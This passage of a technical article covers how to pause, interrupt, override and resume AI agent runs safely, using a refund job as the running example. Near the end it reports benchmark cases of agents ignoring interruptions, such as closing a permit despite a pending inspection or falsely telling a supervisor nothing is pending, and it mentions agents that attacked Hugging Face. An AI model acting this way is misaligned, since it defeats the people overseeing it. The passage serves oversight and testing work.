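LangGraph can also repeat an effect after an ordinary pause. A programmer pauses a run by calling `interrupt`, and the framework saves the state and waits indefinitely for an answer. LangChain's documentation warns that once the answer arrives, the framework restarts the whole node from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again.

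Suppose one node handles a customer, and the company wants a person to approve each email after the refund:

```
node handle_customer:
    refund(customer, 100)
    answer = interrupt("Send this email?")
    if answer == "yes":
        write_entry(customer, 100)
        send_email(customer, 100)
```

The node refunds $100 and pauses. When the supervisor answers "yes", the node starts again from the beginning and refunds another $100. This time `interrupt` returns the answer instead of pausing, and the node writes the entry and sends the email. The result is two refunds, one entry and one email. Over the whole job, the company would pay $40,000 instead of $20,000.

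Every further pause in the node adds a refund. If the code repeats the prompt until it gets a valid answer, a supervisor who mistypes twice before answering "yes" causes four refunds.

**Place the pause first.** Nothing before the pause then has an effect:

```
node handle_customer:
    answer = interrupt("Refund this customer?")
    if answer == "yes":
        refund(customer, 100)
        write_entry(customer, 100)
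        send_email(customer, 100)
```

This is the simplest repair, but the supervisor now has to decide before seeing whether the refund worked.

**Split the node.** LangGraph saves a checkpoint after the first node, and the resumed run starts at the second:

```
node pay:
    refund(customer, 100)

node confirm:
    answer = interrupt("Send this email?")
    if answer == "yes":
        write_entry(customer, 100)
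        send_email(customer, 100)
```

**Attach an idempotency key.** The refund request still goes out twice, but the payment service carries it out once:

```
node handle_customer:
    refund(customer, 100, key = "refund-job-7-customer-84")
    answer = interrupt("Send this email?")
    ...
```

The first two repairs cover only pauses. If the process crashes just after the refund, LangGraph may still run the node again, so the refund needs a key whichever layout the programmer chooses. The key may expire over the weekend, so splitting the node is also worthwhile.

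AWS recommends generating the key inside a logged step, because a key generated elsewhere changes on replay. Letting the model choose the key is riskier. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a simulated bank transfer with a reference number it chose itself, then restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent wrote a new number and the bank accepted a second transfer. None of 10 trials without the restoration produced a duplicate. The model, Qwen3-32B, is fairly small, but a stronger one could also choose a new number, because the restored transcript doesn't contain the old one.

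Splitting nodes makes a program longer, and some programmers dislike it. Anthony, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, complained that dividing nodes "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". Anthony's team had also found duplicate log lines after every resumption. The reply was that restarting the node is intended, and that the team could either split its nodes or store a marker in the run's state to skip work already done. Anthony chose to split them. One team's experience doesn't show how common the complaint is. For a payment, the marker would be the weaker choice, because the process could crash after issuing a refund but before storing the marker.

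As a lighter alternative, LangChain suggests keeping one node and wrapping each operation in a "task" whose result the framework saves. Smaller steps also have a drawback in Temporal, where they make the event history longer.

### A tool call without a result

Even if no payment is repeated, a run may fail to resume because its transcript is incomplete. In Anthropic's interface, each tool call has an identifier, and the harness returns the result under the same identifier, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. Every call needs a result in the next message. If one is missing, the interface returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*. The refund run's transcript ends with a request for customer 84 that has no result, so the harness must repair the transcript before the model can continue.

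This happens often enough that *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, has a separate category for trials in which the model's server rejects the restored history before the model can act.

The harness could make the transcript acceptable in several ways, some of them harmful:

- If it enters "refund completed", the model may email customer 84 about money that never arrived.
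- If it enters "refund failed", the model may send the refund again. Anthropic notes that Claude retries two or three times when a tool rejects a request as invalid.
- If it deletes the request, the model has no sign that anyone tried to pay customer 84.

Cloudflare's agent framework, Think, records an error in the transcript for each interrupted call. According to Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, this is meant to keep the model from silently repeating the call and the provider from rejecting the transcript. Programmers can change the entry, for example by turning it into ordinary text if the call was a question to the user, because an unanswered question has not failed.

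For a payment, the harness should enter text that leaves the outcome open, such as "Outcome unknown. The payment may have gone through. Do not send it again." The harness must still block a second refund, since a model may ignore the text. Once the payment service confirms what happened, the harness can replace the entry with the refund's real amount and reference number.

A model can also repeat work if its history leaves out the interruption. Developers of OpenAI's coding agent Codex found that after a user interrupted the model, it sometimes repeated earlier actions, such as reopening a request to merge code. Their change, titled *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, adds a marker to the history to show the model that the turn was aborted.

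### Speech that the listener did not hear

When a caller interrupts a voice agent, the transcript can include words the caller never heard, because the model usually produces speech faster than the speaker plays it. Suppose the agent generates "Your refund is $100 and will arrive in ten days", and the caller interrupts after "$100". If the full sentence stays in the transcript, the model may respond as if the caller had heard about the ten days.

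The harness therefore has to cut the record back to what the caller heard. OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for spoken conversations, has a command for this. The program playing the audio reports how many milliseconds it played, and the server removes the rest. The server also deletes the reply's text transcript so no unheard words remain in the model's context.

The harness should cut only the speech from the transcript. If the agent issued a refund while it was talking, the tool call and its result have to stay, because the interruption did not reverse the refund.

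### Changes during a long pause

A run that resumes after a weekend may find that the program, its credentials or the facts have changed.

Changing the code while a run is paused can break the replay. Suppose an engineer fixes the refund run on Saturday by adding a lookup of the amount owed before each refund. On Monday, the replayed code issues a lookup for customer 1 where the log shows a refund. Temporal stops the replay and keeps retrying until somebody fixes the mismatch. Before installing new code, a programmer can run a Temporal replay test, which checks whether the code still fits earlier histories. Versioning can also prevent the mismatch by letting a run that began under the old code follow the old path.

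A mismatch that stops the run is safer than one that passes unnoticed. LangGraph matches a person's answers to the pauses in a node by order. If an engineer added the question "Charge this customer $10?" before "Send this email?", a supervisor's "yes" to the email could approve the charge. For the refund run, it would be simpler to leave the old run closed and start a new one with the corrected code and a list of the customers still unpaid.

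**Expired credentials.** If every credential has expired, the run fails at its first request and does no harm. Partial expiry is worse: if the payment key still works but the database password does not, the run pays the next customer but cannot record the payment. Ding and colleagues also warn that a stored credential may keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes how Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, lets a paused tool run again with fresh credentials. The framework checks that the tool's original input has not changed, so nobody can use the restart to alter a refund.

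**Changed facts.** A checkpoint preserves what was true when the harness saved it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a saved list of staff who may receive confidential documents. If someone leaves the company during the pause, the resumed agent may still send them the documents. In the refund run, a shop may have refunded a customer in the meantime. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before any step that changes something.

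### Approvals that work more than once

An approval normally covers one action, but a checkpoint saved just after the approval still records it as unused. Wu and colleagues describe a payment workflow that saves its state after the approval and doesn't save again until both the payment and the receipt check have finished. If the receipt check fails after the payment and the run returns to the earlier checkpoint, it can pay again under the same approval.

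The service that acts on an approval can prevent its reuse by recording that it has been used. Zheng and colleagues tested this by restoring an agent that held a single-use approval. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while a service that recorded used approvals rejected every reuse. The test was very small, but the mechanism does not depend on the model.

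Two copies of a run can also use the same approval at once, such as when a supervisor double-clicks "approve" and two servers respond. Khan had up to 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph run together. When all 16 did, one approval produced 16 effects in all ten trials, on both databases tested. The risk lasted about as long as the approved step took to run, so a slow payment leaves more time for a duplicate. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before starting the step, and the database accepts only the first claim.

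Changing an answer can also fail. When Khan returned to the same pause and gave a different answer, LangGraph saved the new answer but acted on the old one in all 80 trials with Claude models. A supervisor who approves a refund and then wants to reject it should therefore cancel the run instead of answering again.

### What to check on Monday

Before resuming the refund run, the supervisor or the harness should:

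1. Confirm that every worker from Friday has ended, and that only one process can resume the run.
2. Compare the saved record with the payment service's list of refunds. Settle customer 84 and enter the result in the transcript.
3. Test any new code against the saved history, or start a new run for the unpaid customers.
4. Try each credential with a harmless request, such as a lookup, and confirm that the run should still have it.
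5. Look up again what the company owes each remaining customer.
6. Get a new approval if the old one has been used or has expired, or if it covers a different customer or amount.
7. Process one customer, check that the payment service shows exactly one new refund, and only then continue with the rest.

Automatic recovery needs an age limit, because it may start before anyone has made these checks. If the interrupted turn is more than a few minutes old, Cloudflare's guide suggests keeping the partial answer but not continuing the work. With that rule, a server that restarts on Sunday night would leave the refund run paused for the supervisor.

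## What happens when a person changes the work and hands it back?

While the refund run waits until Monday, the supervisor may correct some of the data it uses. Suppose each customer's record also states how much the company owes them, and the workflow read the records of customers 81 to 100 in one batch on Friday. On Saturday, the supervisor notices that the records of customers 91 to 100 list $110 when the company owes each of them $100, and corrects all ten.

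On Monday, the run resumes without looking up the amounts again. The model still has Friday's copies in its transcript, so it requests a refund of $110 for customer 91. Its database tool saves the whole record each time, so adding the refund entry also restores the old amount:

| Customer 91 | Amount owed, according to the record | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | $110 | None |
| Saturday, after the correction | $100 | None |
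| Monday, after the agent's write | $110 | $110 |

By the time the run finishes customer 100, the company has overpaid $100 and lost all ten corrections. Database engineers call this a lost update. It is hard to spot afterwards, because the refund, the entry, the email and the amount owed all show $110. The run even satisfies the rule that a refund must match the amount owed.

A tool that could add an entry but not change the other fields would have preserved the corrections. The company would still have overpaid, but comparing the refunds with the amounts owed would have revealed the overpayments. To prevent them, the harness has to detect on Monday that the agent's copy is out of date.

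### Locks and version checks

A lock helps only if the harness takes it at the right time. If the supervisor locks customer 91's record on Saturday and releases it after making the correction, the agent can still overwrite the correction on Monday. If the run kept its own locks throughout the pause, staff couldn't correct the locked records all weekend. The harness should take the lock on Monday, reread the record, compare it with the version the model used, and write before releasing the lock. Ordinary code can do this in milliseconds, as long as it doesn't wait for the model while holding the lock.

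For a version check, the database gives each record a number that rises with every change. Customer 91's record might be at version 5 on Friday and version 6 after the correction. On Monday, the harness sends a write that applies only if the record is still at version 5, so the database rejects it. An epoch check would have let this write through, because the resumed run is the current one and the epoch doesn't show whether the record has changed since the run read it.

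The drawback is that harmless changes raise the version too. If a colleague notes a phone call in customer 92's record, the database will refuse the agent's next write there, although the refund is still correct. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often this happens with a test system called ShiftGuard. It covers 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. Between the agent's reading and its write, another program makes a change that either makes the action unsafe or leaves it safe. The researchers ran 3,520 trials of each kind of check on a real database, with scripted actions in place of a model:

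| The write goes ahead if | Harmless changes that block it | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Safe completions, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| This record has not changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The version check blocked every harmless change to the record, which made up 80% of all harmless changes. The other 20% were elsewhere in the database. A company's rate of needless refusals will therefore depend on how often staff and other programs change the same records. In a separate test with 16 programs making changes at random times, raising the harmless share of those changes from 10% to 70% raised the version check's needless refusals from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts.

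The last row of the table describes a condition check, which tests the facts that make the action right. For customer 91, it could be:

```
add an entry for a $110 refund to customer 91
only if the amount owed is $110
and the record shows no earlier refund
```

The colleague's phone note would not affect this write, but the supervisor's correction would block it. However, the check can catch only the dangers its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that the conditions did not mention, such as another job starting to use a file the agent was about to delete. All five got past the condition check every time, though the version check stopped the three that changed the record itself.

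The refund run could combine the two. The harness proceeds if the record's version is unchanged. Otherwise, it rereads the record and proceeds only if every difference is in a field that the company has listed as harmless, such as phone notes. It refers any other change to a person, so an unforeseen harmful change delays the refund instead of causing a wrong payment.

The harness should store the version number instead of relying on the model to repeat it. In a replay of 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models, 4.9% led to unsafe writes when the version number came from the model, and none did when it came from the harness. One model, Phi-4-mini, misreported the version number it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and the wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version.

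For a refund, the harness also has to check before it pays. If it checks only when it adds the entry, the $110 has already gone. The harness can first try to mark customer 91's record as "paying $110", which the database accepts only if the amount owed is still $110, and send the refund only if the mark is accepted. While the mark is there, the database rejects changes to the amount, and the supervisor can see why.

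### After a refused write

A refusal protects the record, but the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested how the refusal message affects retries, using four small models and cases in which no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, and 26.6% of the time when it included the current record instead. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message also said that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and the value found.

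A useful refusal for customer 91 would therefore read "Not saved: the amount owed is now $100, not $110". The database still has to check the next attempt, because even the clearest message didn't stop every retry.

### Approvals given on old information

An approval can become outdated in the same way as a record. Suppose a colleague approved the remaining 116 refunds on Friday from a list of names and amounts. On Monday, the approval for customer 91 is unused, has not expired, and covers exactly the $110 that the agent is about to pay. But the colleague approved $110 because the record showed that the company owed it, and the company no longer owes that amount.

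The harness can store the facts behind each approval and compare them with the current record just before acting. Which facts it compares matters as much here as for writes. Suppose staff add phone notes over the weekend to the records of 30 other customers still awaiting refunds. If any change to a record cancelled its approval, the company would have to approve 40 refunds again, although only the ten corrected ones need a decision. Someone who sees 30 unnecessary requests may approve the other ten without checking them.

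ShiftGuard's failures show that such a check needs to cover expiry dates and use up-to-date permissions. One condition required an approval but did not mention its expiry date, so the system granted access on an expired approval in all 20 trials. In another version, the check used a stored copy of the permissions that the system refreshed only occasionally, so it allowed actions whose permission had already been withdrawn.

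Even a current approval can change between the check and the action if the two happen in separate systems. When the researchers deliberately placed changes in that gap, 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. When changes came at random times, the share never exceeded 0.5%, because the gap was short. The refund run has such a gap because the company stores approvals and the payment service moves the money. If the supervisor withdraws an approval after the harness has sent the refund, the screen should show "too late to withdraw" instead of "withdrawn".

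### How process control avoids a jolt

Engineers who run chemical plants and boilers have long called a smooth return of control "bumpless transfer". A controller adjusts a valve automatically, an operator takes over by hand for a while, and the controller must then resume without disturbing the plant.

Consider a controller that opens a steam valve to heat a tank. A simplified version of a common design sets the valve opening $u$, in per cent, by

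$$u = K_p e + I$$

where $e$ is the target temperature minus the measured one, $K_p$ is a fixed number, and $I$ is a running total that grows while the tank is too cold. Suppose $K_p$ is 2, the tank is 5 degrees too cold and $I$ is 60, so the valve is 70% open.

The operator now switches to manual and sets the valve to 40%. The tank cools to 10 degrees below the target. If the controller keeps calculating in the background, $I$ keeps growing, perhaps to 75. When the operator switches back to automatic, the formula gives $2 \times 10 + 75 = 95$, and the valve jumps from 40% to 95%. The tutorial *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* traces the problem to the manual adjustment, after which the controller's output no longer matches the value the plant receives.

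The remedy is tracking, in which the controller keeps adjusting its running total to fit the operator's setting while the operator is in charge. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes how the company's controllers do this. In the example, $I$ becomes $40 - 2 \times 10 = 20$. The formula then gives 40, so the valve starts where the operator left it and moves gradually from there.

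In some plants, the target also changes to match the current measurement when the controller resumes, according to the engineer Brian Hrankowsky on ISA Interchange, a blog of the International Society of Automation. The controller then does nothing until the target or the measurement changes.

Like the running total, an agent's transcript carries conclusions from before the person stepped in. For the refund run, tracking means that the harness adds each of the supervisor's changes to the run's records as it happens, so the run starts on Monday with $100 for customer 91. The agent's task list is its target, so it needs the change too. If it still gives $110 for that customer, the agent may treat the supervisor's $100 as an error and change it to $110.

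Automatically accepting the supervisor's changes is risky, because the supervisor may have made a mistake or stopped halfway through an edit. The harness should list the changes and ask the supervisor to confirm them before the handback. A transcript is also harder to correct than a controller, because a controller has one number to reset, while an old value such as $110 may appear in a lookup result, the agent's plan and a draft email.

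### Do agents act on a correction?

If the old amount stays in the transcript, the model has to treat a later message as replacing it. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested this with InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. The researchers first let the agent work on an incomplete or incorrect request, then replayed the run and sent the missing information or correction 60% of the way through.

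The six models all date from 2025. When a message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, compared with about 13% when it never received the message. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23% after receiving the message. Opus also completed more than 50% when the message corrected a mistake. A message that withdrew a requirement made less difference, because an agent that never received the message could often still satisfy the looser request.

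These scores combine the difficulty of the interruption with the difficulty of the tasks, because the comparison runs never received the full request. A correction has to reach the outside system as well as the conversation. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey.

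The timing of the message had a modest effect on Opus, which completed 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. The paper reports that weaker models did worse with later messages, but the evidence looks unreliable because the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website for three of the four timings, which suggests a copying error.

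Opus did worse when the same kind of information came in three separate messages, completing 42% of the tasks. The comparison is rough because the tests used different wordings, but it suggests that giving the agent all ten corrections at once works better. Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the message, so a supervisor could learn a lot by watching the first few customers after a handback.

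A model can also read a correction and reject it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) interrupted models while they worked on maths and programming problems. One problem gave the range of possible scores as 0 to $y$, and an update changed it to 1 to $y$. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when such updates came late.

The researchers attributed roughly 80% of the errors after an update to what they call self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and continues with the original problem. It did this even though it had been told in the initial instructions to expect updates. Self-doubt was rare in GPT-OSS-20B and more common in Qwen3-8B and Magistral Small 1.2.

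Adding a short passage in the model's own voice removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems, but helped only partly with harder maths and programming. The passage stated that the user had provided the update and that the model should now revise its reasoning. Continuing still usually took less total reasoning than starting again.

The main tests used fairly small open models from 2025 without tools, so a current agent may accept corrections more readily. Still, the remedy is easy to copy. The handback message for the refund run could read: "The supervisor has checked and corrected the amounts owed to customers 91 to 100. Each is now $100, and Friday's figures are no longer valid." The harness should add such a confirmation only after checking who made the change, or an outsider could use the same wording to redirect the payments.

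For the refund run, it is even safer to remove the old figures from the model's context and supply each amount from the database when that refund is processed, so the model doesn't have to choose between conflicting figures.

### What does a successor need to know?

Two studies in 2026 measured how much an agent taking over from another agent gains from information about the earlier work. Their results apply only indirectly to handovers between people and agents.

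KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had a Qwen model begin 75 programming tasks. They interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished jobs. Each successor received the same files, along with one of four kinds of information about what had happened. The table gives the share of jobs that three successors solved and the median number of events, meaning model actions and tool results, that each needed:

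| Information besides the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| The full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| A summary in prose | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| A note with fixed fields | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

The information mainly saved effort and helped less with solving the job. For Qwen and Gemma, the small gains in solving it from summaries and notes could be due to chance. Successors given only the files had to work out why each file had changed and repeat tests that the first agent had run. They needed the most events when the first agent had tried something that failed, because the files didn't show the attempt. The fixed fields therefore covered the changed files, the latest test, what remained uncertain,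 what to verify and what might need undoing.

The full log was the most useful to an agent, but the agent's first prompt then had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with 10,000 with a note instead of the log. A person would take about an hour to read 87,000 characters, so a supervisor taking over the refund run needs something much shorter.

Knowing what has been done does not guarantee that the successor will act on it. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models 739 artificial jobs to continue. In one, an agent had already updated the address on an order, and its successor only had to report the result. Each job had between eight and 17 requirements. GPT-5.4, which did best overall, met all of them in the following shares of jobs:

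| What the successor received | Jobs with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| The latest part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| A summary in prose | 42.8% |
| A structured list of facts, decisions, finished actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| The complete history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

The first three were about the same length, so the structured list made better use of the space. The complete history did better still, but even with it GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42% of the jobs. Directly supplying the correct state helped far more. That result overstates the method's benefit, because the state included the answers the test checked for. It still supports giving a resumed agent a fresh reading of the records, so that the agent doesn't have to work out the current amounts from a long history.

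The structured list's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers also required the agent to report the order's status correctly, the list did worse than the recent transcript for five of the six models, although four of those five differences could be due to chance.

The list also improved the successors' reports more than their actions. Across the six models, the share that correctly reported finished work rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, while the share that kept to the permitted number of updates stayed at about 95%. In 19 jobs, both the recent transcript and the structured list clearly recorded that the address update was complete. Two of the 114 attempts with the list still repeated the update, while none of the attempts with the transcript did. Repeating an address update does little harm, but at the same rate, a list of 83 finished refunds could lead to one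 or two duplicate payments. However good the note is, idempotency keys and checks in the harness are still necessary.

### Recording who changed what, and why

A harness that detects a change to the data must also determine whether the agent or a person made it. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten professional designers who shared a drawing program with an agent. The designers could watch the agent work step by step, which helped them spot misunderstandings early, and most wanted to join in. But the agent could not distinguish their edits from its own, so it sometimes reversed or misinterpreted them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was working.

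The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, which tracks changes made while it is idle, separates the user's changes from its own while it is working, and revises its plan if the two conflict. Twelve other designers made 255 requests to Cleo and worked alongside it during about a third of them. Cleo also had a stop button and let designers speak to it as it worked, and the study did not compare the two agents directly, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from tracking changes.

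The designers' edits had several meanings. Some fixed a single detail, some showed the agent a change to repeat elsewhere, and others finished part of the job the agent had not reached. The supervisor's ten corrections are just as ambiguous. The agent might take them as ten exceptions, or as a sign that every refund of $110 should be $100. The database can record who changed each amount and when, but the supervisor has to state which refunds the change applies to: "these ten customers only" or "check everyone from 85 to 200".

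### What must a person see before taking over?

Son and colleagues found that designers who did not yet know what the agent could do often watched it run to the end, even when they saw a reason to step in. Those who were unsure how to correct it tended to stop it completely. A useful screen therefore shows the options for stepping in as well as the agent's progress.

Feng and colleagues recommend showing the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step, but caution that the displayed reasoning may not match what produced the agent's behaviour. For the refund run, the payment service's list of refunds is better evidence than the agent's explanation. They also recommend letting users read and edit an agent's memory. The supervisor could then find Friday's ten amounts there and correct them along with the database. Their study examined interfaces and did not test whether these features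 help people take over safely.

When the supervisor stops the run at customer 84, a short screen could contain:

| What the supervisor needs to know | The refund run at 10:01 on Friday |
|---|---|
| Who is in control | The supervisor; every worker has confirmed that it has stopped |
| What has happened | 83 refunds totalling $9,130, according to the payment service at 10:01 |
| What is unknown | Whether customer 84's refund went out |
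| What the agent would have done next | Add customer 84's entry, send the email, then start customer 85 |
| What could still happen without a new command | Customer 84's refund may arrive late; no other retries are waiting |
| What nobody can take back | 83 emails |
| What the supervisor can do now | Check customer 84, pay customers by hand, or close the run |

Each figure should include its source and the time it was read. For example, "83 refunds at 10:01" from the payment service shows the supervisor how old the information is, while "83 of 200" from the agent's own record does not. If the supervisor then refunds customer 85 by hand, the harness should immediately mark that customer as paid in the run's record, with the supervisor's name and the payment's reference number. Otherwise, on Monday the agent will find customer 85 listed as unpaid and send another refund.

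## How can an override be tested, and what do the rules require?

A company can test whether its harness would pay customer 85 twice. It deliberately interrupts the refund run in the payment service's test system, using invented customers, and then checks what each outside system actually did.

### Interrupting every step

Each customer has three effects, and an interruption can come at three moments around each one: before the harness sends the request, while the service is handling it, or after the effect but before the harness has saved the reply. That makes nine cases. They differ in which effects exist when the interruption arrives:

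| Moment of the interruption | Refund | Record entry | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | Nothing | Refund | Refund and entry |
| While the service handles it | Perhaps a refund | Refund, perhaps an entry | Refund and entry, perhaps an email |
| After the effect, before the harness saves the reply | Refund | Refund and entry | All three |

Some of these cases look identical from outside. A refund can exist without an entry when the refund's reply is missing or when the harness is about to write the entry. In the first case, the harness has no saved result and may pay again after a restart. A test that interrupts the run only between steps would miss this problem.

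To time the override correctly, the tester puts a small program between the harness and each service. The program can block a request, hold it, or pass it on and withhold the reply, and it triggers the override at the same time. A request that the service is still handling may succeed or fail, so the tester runs each of those three cases twice, once with each outcome, which makes 12 runs per customer. After each interruption, the tester lets the harness recover and resumes the run if the override allows it.

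Testing all five overrides takes 60 runs. If the company plans to correct overpayments with a charge, a corrected entry and a second email, testing those three steps takes another 12 runs for each override.

Repeating the tests for all 200 customers would add little if the same code handles them all. But a model may act differently each time, so the 12 runs are worth repeating. Twenty repetitions make 240 runs, which take 24 minutes at six seconds each, plus recovery time.

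### Comparing the history as well as the final state

Suppose the tester withholds the reply to a $100 refund for customer 84. The resumed run pays again, finds the duplicate and charges the customer $100 to correct it:

| | Uninterrupted run | Interrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Net amount received | $100 | $100 |
| Entries in the customer's record | One, for $100 | One, for $100 |
| Emails | One | One |
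| Payments in order | Refund $100 | Refund $100, refund $100, charge $100 |

A test that compares only balances, entries and emails would pass this run. The customer would still see three transactions on a bank statement, and if the charge had failed, the company would have lost $100. A test that checks only the company's own records is even weaker, because they may not show the second payment, as in Khan's test of CrewAI.

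The history therefore needs its own rules. For a stop, they could be:

- Each customer receives at most one refund.
- An entry follows its refund, and an email follows its entry.
- No new customer starts after the stop.
- Every step with an unknown outcome appears on a list for the supervisor.

Under the last rule, a run can pass without finishing. A test that checks only whether the job is complete would fail a run that correctly leaves customer 84's case open.

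The test can also be faulty. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that records the final state and every effect. At first, it reported that no run had produced its effects exactly once, because the scoring code had left a field empty. The researchers recalculated the figures from the logs and tested the scorer on 72 prepared cases, including runs with a duplicate effect, a missing effect or steps in the wrong order. It scored all of them correctly. A company can check its own test by planting a double refund and confirming that the test detects it.

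### UndoBench's results by moment of failure

UndoBench runs each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a single fault. This separates agents that can't do the job from agents that can't recover. If $C_i$ is 1 when the normal run of pair $i$ succeeds and $F_i$ is 1 when the faulty run succeeds, the recovery rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

so a pair counts only if the agent could do the task without the fault. In one storage task, no normal run succeeded, so the task reveals nothing about recovery.

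The main study has 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. It covers only one kind of fault, in which the service carries out the request but the reply is lost. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal runs. In pairs where they completed the normal run, they recovered from the fault 47% of the time.

Repeating the call produced a duplicate effect in 53% of trials. Adding idempotency keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. Where the services did recognise them, keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% on the subscription task and from 65% to 100% on the wire-transfer task.

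Newer commercial models did not do better. In a second set of 5,760 runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered 21% of the time when they repeated the call and 33% when they used keys. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, the rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model's provider returned an invalid response before the agent had called any tool.

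Separate experiments with the commercial models moved the fault to other moments. Four tasks allowed a comparison of all three:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Attach idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local log of calls | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before repeating | 77% | 26% | 75% |

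Before the change, repeating is safe and extra machinery adds nothing. During the change, a group of steps can be left half-finished, and a key for each call cannot repair that. Checking first worked for only one of the four tasks, the release of a new version of a cloud service. The check showed that the new version was already installed, so the agent moved on to directing traffic to it. In a Git task, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to deal with it. The harness for the refund run therefore needs to be able to fill in a missing entry as well as detect it.

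The good result for checking after a lost reply needs caution. Sah and colleagues added the method after the main study. In a test of all 12 tasks, it could not detect the outcome in seven, so it sent nothing more and scored 100%. Sending nothing was always right in this test because the effect had already happened. If the request had never arrived, the same choice would have left the customer unpaid. A company's own test should include both situations and return the same timeout for each, as Li's Limbo does.

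UndoBench's keys also differ from those a refund job needs. UndoBench calculates each key from the task, the tool and the details of the call, so two identical calls count as one. A customer owed two separate $100 refunds would receive only the first.

Several kinds of failure remain untested. UndoBench defines a category for faults during compensation, such as a timeout while charging back a duplicate refund, but has no results for it. It also has no results for a crash between the harness receiving a reply and saving it, two faults in the same run, or faults that spread. The services are simulated, and repeating the 12 tasks many times does not make them more varied.

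No person intervenes in these tests either. The agent is expected to finish the job despite an error, whereas a supervisor who presses stop may not want it finished. The results therefore apply best to resuming a paused run, and the company has to add its own tests for stopping, reversing and taking over a run.

### Does the agent obey an interruption?

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests the model's behaviour rather than its recovery from faults. One of its five risk types is "supervision and control failure", in which an agent does not respond properly when someone should be able to monitor, interrupt, correct or audit it.

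Human experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 narrower risks, and a model expanded the set to 1,072. Each scenario runs for up to four turns with simulated tools, while another model plays a user who pressures the agent to continue. In an example from a different type of risk, an agent checks a building permit and finds that a fire inspection is still pending. After two more messages urging it to hurry, the agent closes the permit anyway.

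Jia and colleagues score each episode in two ways. Ordinary code records whether the agent called a tool that the scenario defines as unsafe. A judge model then reads the whole record, including the tool calls and their results, and labels the episode safe or unsafe.

If the scenario forbids refunds during a pause, the first score would catch an agent that replies "I have paused" and then requests another refund. The second score could also catch an agent that makes no forbidden call but tells the supervisor that nothing is pending while a refund is still being processed.

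Across 12 models, the judges labelled 47.1% of episodes unsafe on average, and several models exceeded 70%. This average covers all five types of risk, so it does not show how often agents ignored interruptions. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o mini, are old. Explicit warnings about the limits of the agent's authority reduced unsafe behaviour for most types of risk.

A bad score matters most where people pause or redirect an agent by typing to it, but scoring well doesn't show that the stop button works.

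### Stand-down drills

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an unsigned Homeland Security Newswire article, describes a stand-down drill that tests the whole system by checking that agents told to stop have lost access to systems and are no longer doing anything. It recommends passing the drill before giving agents any access, and testing them as a team because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together.

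Two similar proposals add detail. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for internet providers:

1. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make. They include a pending message to a supplier and a queued update to an account.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
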